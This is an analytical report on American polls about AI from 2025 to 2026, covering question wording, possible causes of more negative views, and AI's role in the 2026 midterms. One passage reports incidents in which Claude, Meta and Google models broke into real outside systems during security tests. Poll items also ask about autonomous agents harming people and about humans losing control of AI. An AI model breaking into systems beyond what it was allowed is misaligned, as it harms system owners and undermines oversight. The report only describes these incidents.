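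Most adults (74%) wanted colleges to teach students how to use AI, and how colleges do this may partly determine whether AI strengthens or weakens students' thinking. Contractor and Reyes reviewed six experiments that steered learners toward using AI as a tutor or study aid. In four of them, later test scores rose by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations (SD). Instruction alone was less reliable. Written guidance raised scores by 0.22 SD in one experiment. In another, students who received it pasted fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam results did not improve.

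## Spring and summer 2026: what other polls found and why views may have soured

Quinnipiac's 55% in March 2026 was near the top of the range that national pollsters reported that spring and summer. On broadly similar questions, 36% to 57% of respondents gave the negative answer.

The highest figure comes from NBC News (2026), which asked voters to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. The lowest comes from *March 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of likely voters by the polling firm Echelon Insights. The yearly survey that Gallup runs with Bentley University, an April poll by Fox News (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) fall in between.

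| Poll | Question | Third answer offered | Respondents | Negative | Positive | Negative among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, Feb. 27–March 3 | "The risks outweigh the benefits of AI", or the reverse | None | Voters; two thirds or more by phone, the rest online | 57% | 34% | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 19–23 | In your day-to-day life, "more good than harm" or "more harm than good" | None | Adults; phone | 55% | 34% | 62% |
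| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb. 17–March 20 | Impact of AI on the US over the next 10 years | "Equal" | Adults; online panel | 42% | 17% | 71% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | Equal amounts of both | Adults; Gallup's standing panel | 39% | 9% | 81% |
| Fox News, April 17–20 | Whether AI "mostly helps" or "mostly hurts" people's daily lives | "Doesn't make much difference" | Voters; three quarters by phone, the rest online | 38% | 33% | 54% |
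| Echelon Insights, March 12–16 | Whether AI will be "more helpful or harmful for humanity" | "Unsure" | Likely voters; online | 36% | 39% | 48% |

The table leaves out Pew Research Center's regular question on whether adults are more concerned or more excited about AI, because it measures feelings rather than expected effects. In June 2025, half of adults were more concerned than excited.

### What a third answer does

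Much of the difference between the polls comes from the answers they offered people who did not want to pick a side. Gallup offered "equal amounts of harm and good", and 52% chose it.

If Gallup had dropped the "equal" answer and its respondents had then divided exactly as Quinnipiac's did, harm would have gained 16 points, good would have gained 25, and 11% would have had no opinion. So Gallup's middle group may lean slightly toward good when made to choose. The 39% who expected more harm even when they could say "equal" probably hold that view more firmly than many of Quinnipiac's 55%.

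No fixed correction can account for the middle answer, though. When Annenberg asked in June and July about AI's impact on education and skills, 29% expected it to be positive, 40% negative and 25% an equal mix. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 27% expected AI to do more good than harm in education, and 64% expected more harm than good. The positive shares are almost the same, so on this subject the middle answer seems to have attracted mainly people who would otherwise have said "harm".

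Fox's third answer, that AI doesn't make much difference, suits people who hardly notice AI, while Gallup's middle category also fits those who think it does a great deal of both good and harm. Quinnipiac offered neither option. In its March survey, 17% of adults said AI did not affect their lives at all, but only 11% had no opinion on whether it would do more harm or good. At least 6% of adults therefore reported no current effect but still predicted harm or good.

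Offering an "unsure" option also reduces the share of people who choose either side. A quarter of Echelon's respondents chose it, more than twice the share who volunteered that they had no opinion in Quinnipiac's poll. The effect can be much larger on a subject people know little about. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI's developers represented people's interests and included "don't you know enough about it to say" as an option, 46% chose it.

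But the difference in "unsure" responses cannot explain the whole gap between Echelon and Quinnipiac. Even if 14 points moved from "unsure" to "harmful", bringing Echelon's unsure share down to Quinnipiac's level, only 50% would expect harm, compared with Quinnipiac's 55%. Echelon also surveyed a different population, asked about AI's effect on humanity, and put the question after several others about AI, including one on how reliable people found it.

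### Harm to whom

People tend to expect AI to be worse for others than for themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society, the average American and themselves. Forty-nine percent chose one of the top two risk ratings for society, 35% for the average American and 24% for themselves. The same people answered all three questions, so differences between samples cannot explain the gap between 49% and 24%.

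About a quarter of respondents gave AI's expected benefits one of the top two ratings, whether the question concerned society, the average American or themselves. Respondents were more optimistic about AI's effect on themselves because they feared less harm.

Fox found something similar in April, when 38% of voters said AI mostly hurt people's daily lives and only 30% said it mostly hurt their own. But fewer voters also said it mostly helped their own lives (26%) than people's in general (33%), and 43% said it made little difference to them. "Hurts" therefore led "helps" by about the same margin in both cases, 5 points for people in general and 4 points for oneself.

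The part of life a poll asks about matters more than either of these contrasts, and can produce a majority for or against AI. In the same Fox poll, 63% said AI mostly hurt privacy and 56% said it mostly hurt job creation, but only 32% said it hurt American competitiveness. Annenberg found that 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research.

These results suggest that Quinnipiac would have found even more pessimism if it had asked about society instead of people's own daily lives. They also make its 55% look surprisingly high next to the 30% who told Fox that AI mostly hurt their own life. Much of that gap arises because Quinnipiac didn't offer a third answer, as Fox did. Some of the rest may arise because Fox asked about AI's effects now and Quinnipiac asked about its future effects, and people who are unharmed today can still expect harm later.

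Small wording changes like these can also produce a false trend. In January, when Fox asked whether AI had helped or harmed voters personally "so far", 20% said it had harmed them. In April, 30% said it mostly hurt their life. The questions differ enough that the 10-point gap is not evidence of a rise. The contrast with November 2025 isn't either. Half of voters then called AI a good thing in day-to-day life, according to Balara (2025) in *How do voters feel about AI?*, but Fox had asked whether AI was good or bad, not whether it helped or hurt.

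### Phone calls, screens and the order of questions

People answering on a screen see "unsure" listed with the other answers, while people answering by phone have to think of it themselves unless the interviewer reads it out. Some people may also be reluctant to admit to a live interviewer that they have no view.

Listeners also tend to favor the last answer they hear, because it is freshest in their memory. Quinnipiac's published question ends with "more harm than good", and its questionnaire contains no mention of rotating the answers. NBC's interviewers rotated the two answers and still found 57% on the negative side, so a fixed order probably added little to Quinnipiac's figure. A fixed order can't explain the rise from 2025, because Quinnipiac used the same order in both years.

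The online surveys by commercial firms were the most favorable to AI. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people through web panels in March and found 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic about AI's future development. In Echelon Insights' *April 2026 Consumer Omnibus* (2026), 45% of adults saw AI as more of an opportunity and 38% as more of a threat.

People who take surveys online do not necessarily view technology more favorably. Annenberg's respondents also answered online, and negative expectations outnumbered positive ones among them by more than two to one. Annenberg drew its panel from a random sample of the population, which may matter more than whether people answered online. Echelon's respondents do not seem to use AI more than Quinnipiac's, since 25% of them said they never used it, compared with the 27% who volunteered this to Quinnipiac.

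NBC and Fox both combined phone and online interviews, but comparing the two groups would not show whether the interview method affected the answers, because people who answer a call differ from people who tap a link. To test that, a pollster would have to recruit one sample and randomly assign each person to a phone or online interview.

Earlier questions in a poll can also affect later answers. Before asking about AI, NBC's interviewers asked voters whether the economic and political systems were "stacked against people like me", and 59% agreed. They also asked more than half the sample whether the very rich and powerful were above the law. Questions on immigration and voting came in between, which should have weakened any effect. Still, a voter who has just agreed that the system favors the powerful may think more readily of AI's risks.

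### What the 55% measures

Quinnipiac's 55% is the share of adults who chose "more harm than good" when a live interviewer asked them to predict AI's effect on their own lives and offered only two answers. It includes both people with strong convictions and people who would have said "about equal" or "no difference" if they could.

The 55% figure does not measure how much harm people expect, since someone who fears losing a career counts the same as someone who expects more frustrating customer service. It also does not measure how many people AI has already hurt, or how many would rather do without it.

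NBC's 57% to 34% confirms Quinnipiac's result less closely than it appears to, because both polls used the design that pushes people to take sides, and NBC asked about risk. Someone can think a technology's risks outweigh its benefits and still expect it to do them more good than harm. Still, in all six polls in the table, at least a third of respondents gave the negative answer, and in five of them that answer was more common than the positive one.

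### Whether the rise is real

Gallup also found that opinion of AI had worsened. The share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. That is a relative increase of about one quarter, almost the same as Quinnipiac's. Such changes within one pollster's series are easier to interpret than differences in levels between polls, which are hard to compare.

If Gallup interviewed at least 1,000 adults each year and its design effect was about 1.6, its 8-point rise is larger than the margin of error of about 5 points. This makes it much less likely that Quinnipiac's new question order caused the whole rise in its own poll, because the two pollsters would have had to make similar mistakes in the same year.

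Gallup's series, however, starts earlier than Quinnipiac's, and its 2026 figure only returned to about the 2023 level of 40%, after two lower years. Quinnipiac first asked the harm-or-good question in 2025, so its baseline may be near a low point.

Young adults are the exception. Among people aged 18 to 29, Gallup's harm figure went from 30% in 2023 to 27%, then 36%, then 47% in 2026. They make up about a fifth of adults, so the figure for everyone aged 30 and over must have been about 42% in 2023, 30% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. Older adults had become more negative within the year but were still a little less negative than in 2023. (The 11-point rise among the young from 2025 to 2026 is larger than chance would usually produce only if Gallup interviewed about 250 or more of them each year.)

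Most other pollsters also found young adults more pessimistic than older ones about AI's effect on the country or society. In Annenberg's spring survey, 53% of people aged 18 to 29 expected a negative impact on the US, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that voters under 30 in Fox's poll were more likely to say "hurts" than "helps" in all six areas. In Blue Rose's poll, by contrast, respondents aged 18 to 34 were the most optimistic age group, by 47% to 36%. In Quinnipiac's March survey, Gen Z's views of AI's effect on their own daily lives exactly matched the average.

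Views seem to have stopped worsening after March, at least for a while. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July. The share of its full sample expecting AI to have a negative impact on the US went from 42% to 39%, which could easily be due to chance.

### Bad answers

Chetan Jaiswal, the Quinnipiac computer scientist, summed up the March results as "too little trust, too little regulation, and too much fear about jobs". He gives several explanations, and each implies that something different should also have changed.

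One possibility is that people tried AI and found it disappointing. In Gallup's survey of people aged 14 to 29, *The AI Paradox: More Exposure, Less Confidence Among Gen Z*, even frequent users were less excited about AI than a year earlier, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Gen Z reports more negativity about AI, flat usage in survey* (2026). Many people have had bad experiences with AI. Eom and colleagues found that 53% had seen it give a wrong answer "that sounded real". When Echelon asked people with an unfavorable view of AI to explain it in their own words, the most common reason was poor trust and reliability, given by 26%.

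Gallup's findings count against disappointment as the main cause, because people came to think better of AI's abilities between 2023 and 2026. The share who thought AI did worse than people fell by 7 points for driving, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. Quinnipiac's trust figures did not change between 2025 and 2026. Heavy users also remain the least negative group in Annenberg's surveys. In June and July, 29% of them expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of non-users.

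Frequent users can become less enthusiastic about AI and still view it more favorably than everyone else, so bad experiences may explain part of the change among young people. But they are a poor explanation for the overall change.

### Layoffs and data centers

Job displacement, which Gallup described as "a top concern", better fits the timing of the change in views. The share of adults expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years rose from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. Among people aged 18 to 29, it rose from 62% to 75%, while the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. The share expecting fewer job opportunities also rose sharply in Quinnipiac's polling.

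The earlier years fit less well, because Gallup's harm figure fell by 9 points from 2023 to 2024 while the share of adults who said AI would reduce jobs stayed at 75%. Overall opinion can evidently shift considerably without a change in fear of job losses.

Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation in Quinnipiac's poll, but Gallup found that young adults were less likely than average to expect fewer jobs, and that people aged 45 to 59 were more likely, at 84%. Gallup asked about the next ten years, while Quinnipiac gave no time frame, which might matter if young people expect the first job losses to be in the positions they are about to apply for. Until another pollster repeats one of the two questions, it is safer to say that young adults' fears grew quickly than that young adults are the most worried.

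News about data centers is another popular explanation, but Annenberg's data weigh against it. Opposition to data centers grew very fast over the same year, and people can imagine their own electricity bills rising. Yet Annenberg found that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points while expectations of AI's impact on the country did not worsen. People can apparently become more opposed to a local building project without changing what they think of the technology. In Echelon's survey, 8% of those with an unfavorable view of AI mentioned the environment, and electricity costs did not appear as a separate category.

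### Distrust of those who gain

In April 2025, Jaiswal warned that without transparency "confidence in both business and government erodes fast". Several results from the following year seem to fit this warning. More of Quinnipiac's respondents said the people leading AI development did not represent their interests. In Gallup's survey, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

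Young people, whose view of AI worsened most in Gallup's survey, also lost the most trust in the companies using it. That is the best evidence for this explanation, but the results would look the same if young people had soured on AI for some other reason and then come to trust everyone connected with it less.

Distrust of businesses does not easily explain why views soured. In Gallup's longer series, trust in businesses' use of AI was lower in 2024 than in 2026, yet fewer people in 2024 thought AI did more harm than good. A more general resentment does not fit the timing either. NBC found that 59% thought the system was stacked against them, almost the same as the 57% in September 2022.

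### Alarming messages

Some industry leaders blame people who warn about AI's dangers. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained on the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026 that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" with "doomer" stories.

AI companies have also issued warnings. In May 2025, a month after Quinnipiac's first large survey, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. People have some reason to believe such a warning when it comes from someone selling the technology.

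Warnings about machines taking over don't seem to explain why views soured, because few people who dislike AI mention them. In Echelon's survey only 6% did, compared with 21% who named job displacement. Losing control of AI is still a common worry when a pollster raises it. When Echelon asked everyone to choose between two risks, 33% worried more about humans losing control of AI and 49% about job losses and economic disruption.

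This evidence is weaker against the idea that warnings about jobs soured views, because a person might say "job displacement" either after hearing Amodei's forecast or after a cousin lost a job. People often can't tell where they picked up an opinion, so asking for their reasons won't show whether a message or the events it describes influenced them.

### General gloom

Americans may have become more negative about AI because they had become more negative about nearly everything. A question that Fox asks about the economy moved in a similar way to Gallup's question about AI:

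| | Economy "getting worse" for you and your family (Fox) | AI does more harm than good (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 70% | 40% |
| 2024 | 64% | 31% |
| 2025 | 55% | 31% |
| 2026 | 70% | 39% |

Four pairs of numbers are weak evidence, since many unrelated things went down and up again in those years. The last change is also less dramatic than it looks. According to Fox News (2026), the share of voters who said the economy was getting better only went from 28% in April 2025 to 26% in April 2026. Most of the 15-point rise in "worse" came from fewer people volunteering that things were staying the same or that they didn't know. The share who rated economic conditions "poor" was also nearly the same, at 42% in 2025 and 41% in 2026.

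Quinnipiac asked its March 2026 AI questions at the end of a longer political poll, after 15 others on topics including President Trump, the political parties, the war with Iran and household finances. The last two before the AI questions were about gasoline prices and how hard it would be to pay an unexpected $1,000 bill. Thinking about these topics may have made some people more pessimistic when asked whether AI would improve their lives.

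The April 2025 interviews also began with gloomy subjects. Quinnipiac University's *Voters More Than 3 to 1 See Trump's Tariffs Hurting U.S. Economy* (2025) reports the 17 questions numbered before that year's AI section. They covered Trump's performance, tariffs, rising prices, Elon Musk's power in government, and a leaked group chat in which officials had discussed air strikes. Seventy-two percent of voters thought the tariffs would hurt the economy in the short term. The closing questions in 2026 dealt more directly with respondents' own lives, which might have mattered a little, but both groups had just spent several minutes on bad news. Trump's approval had fallen only from 41% to 38% between the two polls.

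The differences between the parties are even harder to reconcile with the idea that general gloom soured views of AI. In March 2026, 72% of Republican voters rated the national economy excellent or good, compared with 6% of Democrats. Yet the parties were only 7 points apart on the harm-or-good question, a much smaller gap than would be expected if views of AI simply followed views of the economy. The poorest households, which higher gasoline prices presumably hurt most, had hardly changed their view of AI since 2025.

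Pessimism about the economy may still have contributed. In Echelon Insights' *April 2026 Consumer Omnibus Questionnaire* (2026), 62% of the 2,012 adults surveyed thought the country's economy was getting worse, and people who expect hard times have more reason to fear a technology that might replace them. In that case, pessimism would have made bad news about AI more frightening rather than souring views on its own.

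### How to separate the causes

The cheapest test would check whether question order affected the answers. Quinnipiac could ask a random half of its next sample the harm-or-good question before any other question about AI, and ask the other half the questions in the 2026 order. With about 1,400 interviews and the usual design effect, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of nearly 7 points. The test could therefore detect an order effect that explains most of the 11-point rise, but not one of 2 or 3 points.

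To compare the other explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to read different true news reports, then ask everyone the harm-or-good question. Five groups would each read about one topic: layoffs, electricity bills, who profits from AI, an executive's warning, or AI making mistakes. A sixth would read something unrelated. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups, the study would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 9,600 in all.

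Such an experiment would show which messages *can* change opinion, but not which ones did between 2025 and 2026, because that also depends on how many people came across each kind of news and how long its effect lasted. For that, researchers need to follow the same people for a year or more and record events that affect them, such as a layoff at their company or a proposed data center in their county. They could then compare how these people's opinions changed after the event with how opinions changed among similar people elsewhere.

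Annenberg has already done part of this. Following the same people reduced the margin of error on its estimate of the change in expected impact from ±4.8 points to ±3.7. It could use the same interviews to check whether people who turned against data centers also became more pessimistic about AI than their neighbors did. But its first survey was in February 2026, after most of the change that needs explaining.

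## September to December 2026: the question repeated and AI in the midterm elections

Quinnipiac repeated the harm-or-good question in September 2026, and the answers had barely changed since March. This time, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 34% expected more good than harm, and 13% had no opinion. Interviewers spoke to 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, and the margin of error was 3.5 points.

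In March, 55% had expected more harm. The margin of error for a change between those two surveys is about 4.8 points, so the 2-point fall to 53% could easily be due to chance. The true change could have been anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. Quinnipiac's phrase "little changed" fits, but the two surveys rule out only a large swing. The 53% is 9 points above the April 2025 figure, about twice the margin of error for that comparison, so the March result is unlikely to be due to one odd sample.

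### Little change after a summer of incidents

Public opinion held steady through a summer of trouble with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, and CNN and The Indian Express reported similar break-ins by models from Meta and Google. The Center for AI Safety reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press that even leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

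These events may have alarmed people without changing their answer. Quinnipiac asked about people's own day-to-day lives, and a break-in at a distant company affects few people day to day. The figure also wouldn't change if people who already expected harm became more alarmed.

YouGov asked how serious AI's risks are, which lets people show that they have become more worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious in a poll conducted with The Economist from September 18 to 21. Quinnipiac's March results had a similar pattern, with the parties 21 points apart on being very concerned about AI but only 7 points apart on expecting harm in their own lives.

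The September survey was mostly about AI safety. If interviewers asked about human survival before asking about daily life, that order should have raised Quinnipiac's harm figure. Question order could therefore be masking a small fall in the figure, but probably not a rise.

### Fear of AI and fear of the people who use it

Most of the September questions were new:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
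| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Greater concern | People using AI to harm humanity 52%, autonomous AI agents doing harm 33%, no harm (volunteered) 2%, no opinion 12% |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
| US guardrails for AI systems | Very important 74%, somewhat 17%, not so important 3%, not at all 4% |
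| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| More important | Safety 81%, staying at the forefront of innovation 14% |
| What US AI companies should do | Slow down 47%, stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated 30%, either of two other options or no opinion 23% |

International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported the result on the choice between safety and innovation, which Quinnipiac's release did not mention in its headline.

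The 73% who were concerned about human survival did not all think AI was likely to end it. Quinnipiac asked about future AI that "could potentially" threaten survival, and someone can be concerned about a one-in-a-thousand chance. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that only 27% of registered voters thought AI was *likely* to cause human extinction, in a poll by the magazine The Argument in late May and early June. Most of this difference probably comes from the wording, though some may come from the incidents over the summer.

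Since 73% of adults were concerned about humanity's survival and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, at least 20% were concerned about survival without expecting AI to make their own lives worse on balance. The two views are separate enough that one can become more common without the other changing.

Brian O'Neill, the Quinnipiac computer scientist, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans. The 19-point gap between the two answers is about three times its margin of error. However, respondents had to say which concerned them more, so people who chose human misuse may also have worried about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The two dangers also overlap, because a criminal can use an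 autonomous agent to attack a bank.

At least 40% of adults were concerned about AI threatening human survival but did not name autonomous agents as the greater danger. The 73% figure therefore does not measure how many people fear machines turning on humanity, even though Quinnipiac's release mentioned "rogue AI agents" when introducing it. Many respondents may have been thinking of human misuse, such as someone using AI to design a weapon.

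*Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a July survey of 1,000 registered voters by the think tank Third Way and the polling firm GBAO, in which voters worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. Questions about AI's long-term growth drew even more negative answers than Quinnipiac's question about daily life. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) describes a CNN poll in which three quarters of Americans felt more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about AI's rapid growth, and nearly nine in ten were more concerned than excited about AI eventually surpassing human intelligence.

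### Distrust of company leaders

Forty-five percent of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. Tamilla Triantoro, the Quinnipiac business professor, said the industry needed "to give people a reason to welcome AI."

It is unclear how this distrust affects responses to the executives' own warnings. People might dismiss a warning as marketing or treat it as an admission. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a view closer to the second from Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who said that warnings from AI executives had reinforced public anxieties. He also connected voters' frustrations to an older distrust of technology companies, especially social media platforms. Quinnipiac could test the effect of distrust by reading everyone the same warning, attributed to a chief executive for half the sample and to a university scientist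 for the other half.

Americans did not have much confidence in politicians either. In AP-NORC's September poll, 31% of adults approved of President Trump's handling of AI (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Asked which party would do a better job on AI, 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. This may help explain the 86% support for *independent* safety standards, since "independent" suggests that neither companies nor politicians would be in charge.

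### Slowing down or stopping

In Quinnipiac's survey, 77% of adults wanted AI companies to slow down or stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. More chose slowing down than stopping, and CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

AP-NORC found a smaller majority on almost the same days. It interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The 13-point gap with Quinnipiac's 77% is far larger than the roughly 4 points that chance could explain.

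The wording probably explains most of the gap between the AP-NORC and Quinnipiac results. AP-NORC asked people to judge the current pace, while Quinnipiac asked what companies should do and gave safety as a reason for stopping. Someone can think the pace has been about right so far but still want companies to stop before they build a more powerful system that nobody has evaluated.

Majorities of both parties thought AI was moving too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In March, 51% of adults had told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they expected, but that question did not measure whether they minded. AP-NORC's result shows that most people did mind the pace.

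Safety standards had 86% support "even if" they slowed development, but the many people who already thought AI was developing too fast would see slower development as a benefit rather than a drawback. The 91% who wanted guardrails were not asked to accept any drawback, and "guardrails" could mean anything from a warning label to a ban.

The choice between safety and staying at the forefront of innovation was a better test, because people had to rank two things they might both want. A still harder test would include Trump's reason for not slowing down, that China could gain an advantage. AP-NORC came close to this by asking how important several goals should be for the government. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, compared with slightly less than half for competing with China. But people could call both goals important, so the poll did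 not show which they would give up.

### How much AI mattered to voters

On September 29, the Quinnipiac University Poll published *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), in which 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. That preference may not determine how they vote, because each candidate also belongs to a party and has positions on taxes, immigration and abortion.

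The same release shows that AI was the issue on which the fewest voters preferred either party:

| Which party would do a better job on | Democrats | Republicans | Democratic lead, in points | No difference (volunteered) | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 55% | 31% | 24 | 8% | 6% |
| Cost of living | 49% | 36% | 13 | 9% | 5% |
| Artificial intelligence | 42% | 29% | 13 | 13% | 16% |
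| Corruption in government | 45% | 33% | 12 | 16% | 6% |
| International conflicts | 48% | 40% | 8 | 6% | 6% |
| The economy | 48% | 42% | 6 | 6% | 4% |
| Immigration | 47% | 44% | 3 | 5% | 4% |

The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI was almost the same as their 12-point lead in the race for the House (51% to 39%), so many voters may have named the party they already supported. When AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer, the Democrats led by only 2 points, with 23% of adults trusting them more and 21% the Republicans. AP-NORC surveyed all adults and Quinnipiac only registered voters, but the extra answer probably accounts for most of the difference.

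The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, before most of the summer's incidents, and only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

According to Jain, 25% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues. In total, 27% thought extinction likely, so only about 2% of voters both held that view and ranked AI in their top two. Another 4% ranked it there but did not think extinction likely. AI was therefore a top-two issue for about 7% of those who thought extinction likely and about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these estimates rough, but fear of extinction seems to have made little difference to whether voters made AI a priority.

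Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see an effect in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain's example was abortion. Ending the constitutional right to it was unpopular beforehand, but polls did not show how much this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. If Jain is right, an AI incident that directly harmed many Americans could make voters care about the issue far more than anything that happened that summer did.

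### Two very different figures after the election

Two later polls appear to contradict each other. Mills reported that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes in the firm's post-election survey. But *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

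Both figures can be right because the pollsters asked different questions. Cygnal's survey measured AI against other issues. The NBC figure concerns AI and data centers alone, and a voter can call several issues "major". A voter who decided mainly on grocery prices and also worried that a data center would raise their electricity bill would count toward NBC's 56% but not toward Cygnal's 1%. Including data centers in the question probably raised NBC's figure too, since they had become a local issue in many places.

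Reason's headline, *It was a data center election after all* (2026), therefore goes too far. The article notes that a majority of voters told exit pollsters data centers were a top issue. This does not show that the issue changed their votes, because someone who was always going to vote Democratic can sincerely call data centers a major factor.

AI could still have decided a close race, even at Cygnal's 1%, because the margin changes by 2 points if 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other. But some of Cygnal's 1% would have voted the same way anyway.

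A pollster could better measure how much AI policy affects votes by showing people pairs of invented candidates whose party, AI policy and tax policy vary at random. The average change in support when a candidate's AI policy changes would show that policy's effect. Exit polls can't isolate this effect because real candidates who differ on AI also differ in other ways.

### What the midterms showed

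Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on November 3. Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for the AI industry* (2026) cited an early Associated Press count in which Democrats had flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. Gage later wrote that they had flipped more than 40 House seats.

AI was newly prominent in the campaign, mostly because of data centers, which candidates of both parties campaigned against. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported in August that Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who had once called the state "the epicenter of AI development", was pushing to restrict data centers in rural areas. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had called Texas the "wild west of data centers". In Wisconsin, Republican Tom Tiffany ran ads attacking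 a Democratic rival as "data center David Crowley".

Democrats then won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Republicans had long governed all three states, which were major sites for data centers.

Voters showed their opposition to data centers most clearly in 41 local ballot measures across ten states. The side opposing development won 40, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. This is roughly what the polls implied. If opposition in these places averaged 65%, as it did nationally in Quinnipiac's March poll, with a standard deviation of 10 points between places, opponents would win about 93% of the measures, or 38 out of 41. Opposition in these places was probably higher than average, since residents or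 officials had chosen to put the question on the ballot. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported exit polls in which large majorities of voters opposed data centers in their own communities.

It is much harder to tell whether AI changed who won congressional seats or governorships. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credited the Democrats' victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), the advocacy group Climate Power said a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters. That advantage does not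 show that the issue won Democrats votes, and Climate Power has an interest in the result.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offered what looks like stronger evidence. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from "AI Skeptic" to "AI Booster", and 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were boosters. It also gave a figure of 60% for defeated Republican senators, but its own count was two of five, or 40%. (A third, Darline Graham of South Carolina, had received large donations from AI interests.)

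The House figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If 85% of House Republicans in competitive districts were boosters, about 13 of 15 losers would be expected to be boosters even if AI had no effect on the vote. To detect such an effect, Newsweek would need to compare boosters with other Republicans in similar districts.

South Carolina perhaps offers the best evidence that AI mattered in a major race. Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Senator Graham after running ads about "Data Center Darline". But the ads also accused Graham of caring more about the president's data center than about living costs, so voters angry about prices or Trump had reason to respond to them too. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek event that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control,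 and weren't angry about one specific thing AI had done.

### Where the campaign money went

AI-focused super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, spent $72.3 million on the elections, according to Gage. Leading the Future, a network that favors lighter regulation and gets much of its money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Groups that campaigned against the AI industry targeted ten candidates, and all ten lost. Gage cautions that most of these targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, so the money's effect is hard to separate from the national swing.

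A third network, Public First, supported candidates of both parties who favored AI safety rules, which helps to separate the effect of party from that of AI policy. Its nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic. Of the candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. If voters had chosen mainly on AI, the Republicans should have done better. The Republicans may have run in harder districts, and nine races are very few, but the results suggest that party mattered much more than AI policy.

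The day after the election, Hashim (2026) similarly concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. This view fits the evidence better than the claim that a backlash against AI won Congress for the Democrats, though AI may still have tipped some close races.

### The prospects for legislation

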